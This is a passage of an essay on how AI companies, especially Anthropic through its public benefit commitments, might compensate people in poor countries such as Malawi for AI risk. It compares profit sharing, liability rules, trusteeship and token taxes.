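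Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh other interests against profit. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the company tells investors that it must balance their financial interests, the interests of "those materially affected by our conduct", and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Willison (2026), a programmer, found that the company's 2021 incorporation papers referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Neither statement of purpose mentions people who bear risks without benefits.

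Anthropic's conduct may materially affect the farmer, and in that sense the company has already accepted that the farmer's interests count. But under Delaware law the directors owe no enforceable duty to people like the farmer. Only shareholders can sue to make the directors balance those interests against others, and in a listed company the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth of them. The retired engineer in California might qualify if the engineer's shares were in Anthropic, but the farmer never could.

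Anthropic made its most concrete promise more recently, in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), which commits 5 percent of its shares to a fund if shareholders approve. The board may add another 2 percent of shares for each 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the value rose 50 percent above that baseline and the board agreed, the fund would own 7 percent, and its holding would be worth slightly more than twice as much. The founders have also pledged 80 percent of their wealth, and Anthropic matches shares that employees pledge to charity. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports the company's estimate that these commitments together amount to roughly 20 percent of its shares.

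Anthropic says the fund might make "direct distributions to specific populations", which could include people like the farmer, but its example is workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so it can decide later whom to pay.

### Fifty cents each

The writer Benjamin Todd puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. One percent of that would be $1 billion, or 50 cents for each of the two billion people who are offline, which is less than it would cost to deliver.

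A share of profits would have paid even less. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million from April to June, so a 1 percent share would have given each person half a cent. From July to September it made an operating loss of $567 million and would have paid nothing. According to Rijo, Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. Without the donation charges it would have made a profit, so people like the farmer would have missed a payment partly because of the company's donations to others.

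Companies and their critics could also argue about which measure of profit to count, while revenue is much harder to dispute. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz estimates that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same months, and attributes most of the net loss to the effect of its rising share price on notes that investors will convert into shares. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that firms will use strategic accounting to escape the Windfall Clause, and these figures show how much room they would have to do so.

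The table compares several possible payments with the $2,400 that would fully compensate the farmer for a 1 percent risk of death. The last row assumes that all two billion people have the farmer's income.

| Source of the money | Total | For each of two billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the two companies' combined revenue | $1 billion a year | $0.50 a year |
| 1% of Anthropic's operating profit, April to June 2026 | $9.7 million | half a cent |
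| The same, July to September 2026 | nothing | nothing |
| OpenAI Foundation, if it gave away 5% of its holdings a year | $8.4 billion a year | $4 a year |
| A 5% stake in Anthropic, for each $1 trillion the company is worth | $50 billion, once | $25, once |
| Windfall Clause, on a profit of $5 trillion | $488 billion a year | $244 a year |
| Full compensation for a 1% risk of death | $4.8 trillion, once | $2,400, once |

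Full compensation for a 1 percent risk would take 48 years of the two companies' entire revenue. The companies cannot pay that at their present size, so anyone who thinks compensation could make such a risk acceptable has to rely on profits that do not exist yet.

Small sums are still useful if a company concentrates them. The same $1 billion would give $45 to every person in Malawi, or pay for a year of the text-message mathematics tutor from Ghana for 200 million pupils. A company that chose Malawi would have to explain that choice to the other countries.

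### Paying for harm

If a criminal used an AI model to shut down a hospital in Lilongwe, the patients might try to sue the company that built the model. On Fletcher's principle they should win. But a company with no property in Malawi could ignore a Malawian court, and American courts sometimes rule that foreign victims must sue in their own countries. In 1984 a gas leak from a plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, killed thousands of people. An American judge ruled that the claims belonged in Indian courts. Union Carbide settled for $470 million in 1989, less than $1,000 for each of the more than half a million people who eventually shared the money.

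Governments made a better arrangement for satellites in a 1972 convention, which requires a state that launches an object into space to pay for any damage the object does on the ground in another country, even if nobody was careless. After a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half what Canada had asked for. A similar treaty for AI would let Malawi claim compensation from the American government, which would then have a financial reason to supervise American AI companies.

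Governments could also require insurance. Owners of American nuclear reactors must each buy private cover, and after a serious accident at any plant they must all pay into a common fund. Together, the insurance and the fund come to roughly $16 billion. If AI companies had to do the same, each would have a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. But after a catastrophe that killed 50 million people, $16 billion would pay $320 for each death.

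The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way for courts to account for disasters too large for anyone to pay for. If an AI system caused a small harm that showed its developer had risked a much larger one, the court would add punitive damages equal to the expected cost of the larger harm. For example, if a breach revealed a one-in-a-million chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe, the company would owe an extra $50 million before any catastrophe happened. This would protect the farmer by making companies more careful. But the money would normally go to whoever had sued, who is much more likely to live in Toronto than in rural Malawi.

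### A say in the decision

A company could also give the people at risk some representation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects three of Anthropic's seven directors and nominates a fourth, as Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Anthropic wants trustees who know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. It could reserve one place for someone from a country with no frontier AI industry and let the African Union choose them. One trustee could hardly represent two billion people, and the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that the trust cannot make everyday decisions. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Still, before a release, such a trustee could ask who would be hurt outside the rich countries and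 object while there was still time to change the plan. Jonker would want the exposed to have much more control than that.

### Rivals, shareholders and export controls

Companies often say that they cannot afford to act alone. That is a weak reason for refusing to share 1 percent of revenue, since Anthropic spent the equivalent of 29 percent of its revenue from July to September on computing at short notice, and a 1 percent price rise would drive away few customers. It is a much better reason for refusing to share 20 percent, or to pause while competitors carry on. An industry-wide levy would solve part of the problem, although Chinese developers that publish their models' weights may earn little from them.

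Shareholders have less power at Anthropic than at most companies. The founders' special share is to carry 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and anyone who buys stock can read about the public benefit purpose beforehand. The founders were therefore freer to be generous. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The founders' gift of five percent of the shares is large, but they made it after a year in which the company's value rose enormously, and no one yet knows what they would do after a bad year.

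Export controls restrict the sharing of chips and models more than the sharing of money. Anthropic supports tighter controls on advanced chips and measures against illicit access to models, to keep them from authoritarian governments. Such rules can affect Malawi by accident, as the June order did, but they do not stop a company from paying for oxygen, vaccines or better maize seed. A company that feared another sudden ban could give those instead.

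### Choosing whom to pay

If only people who gain nothing from AI could collect, anyone who started using a chatbot would lose the payment, and many would hide that they used one. Paying everyone in a district where few people have access to AI would be simpler. A company could send the money by mobile phone, but the poorest people often have no phone. Village committees know who lives where, though they may favour their friends.

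A rich recluse who refuses all AI would be entitled to the payment under the unfairness view. Most donors would rather give his share to someone poor, and he would have little reason to complain if the company spent it on a clinic. The company therefore has a reason to fund public goods in places where most people get no benefit from AI, even though some people who do benefit will use them too.

### When a payment becomes a price

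Payment can also make the danger seem acceptable, which is a practical form of the worry about buying people off. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine. Late pickups there roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the fine ended. Parents seem to have stopped feeling that they were imposing on the teachers and begun to feel that they were buying a service. In the same way, executives who sent the farmer 50 cents a year might come to feel they had bought the right to run the risk.

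Companies may not respond to a charge as parents do, and a large enough one might well deter them, but a small payment could be worse than none. A company could reduce this danger by stating that recipients keep every legal claim, by having people who do not run the payments make the decisions about safety, and by never citing the payments as a reason to release a model. It could also make the payment rise with the risk. If the company owed the farmer $24 for each 0.01 percent of risk, it would save money by making its models safer, provided that an independent assessor, not the company, set the risk figure.

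### Token taxes

Under a tax, companies would not choose who receives the money. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for research on token taxes, a surcharge on the use of AI models. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and companies already bill many customers by the token. A company would owe the government a percentage of what it charged, such as 10 percent. The tax would apply only to final consumers, so a business that used a model to make another product or service would not pay it.

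The country where people use the model would collect the tax, wherever the company keeps its computers or reports its profits. This would help countries with no AI industry, which get little from taxes on company profits. To prevent cheating, Irwin and colleagues want the firms that run the computers to check the number of tokens. If that failed, the authorities would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the model's workings. The same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so Irwin and colleagues propose rates that vary with the language. Otherwise the tax on the same question could be higher in Chichewa than in English.

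O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better than their clause overall, because elected governments would spend the money. They prefer the clause on practical grounds, because it needs the consent of a few firms instead of a political majority and its money can cross borders.

The main weakness of a token tax as a way to honour the farmer's claim is that each country would collect it only on the AI used there. If two people in every 1,000 in Malawi paid $20 a month for AI, which is surely an overestimate, a 10 percent tax would raise about $1 million a year, or 5 cents per Malawian. If 230 in every 1,000 people in a rich country paid the same, the tax would raise about $5.50 per resident. The countries whose people gain least from AI would therefore collect least, and Malawi's own students and shopkeepers would pay part of what it collected.

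Malawi's government would at least control the money, and a company in San Francisco could not withdraw it after a bad quarter. Whether the farmer benefited, through a new clinic for example, would depend on politicians in Lilongwe. To raise a useful sum for the farmer, rich countries would have to send part of their token taxes abroad. Irwin and colleagues list a veto by the AI superpowers among the objections to the tax.
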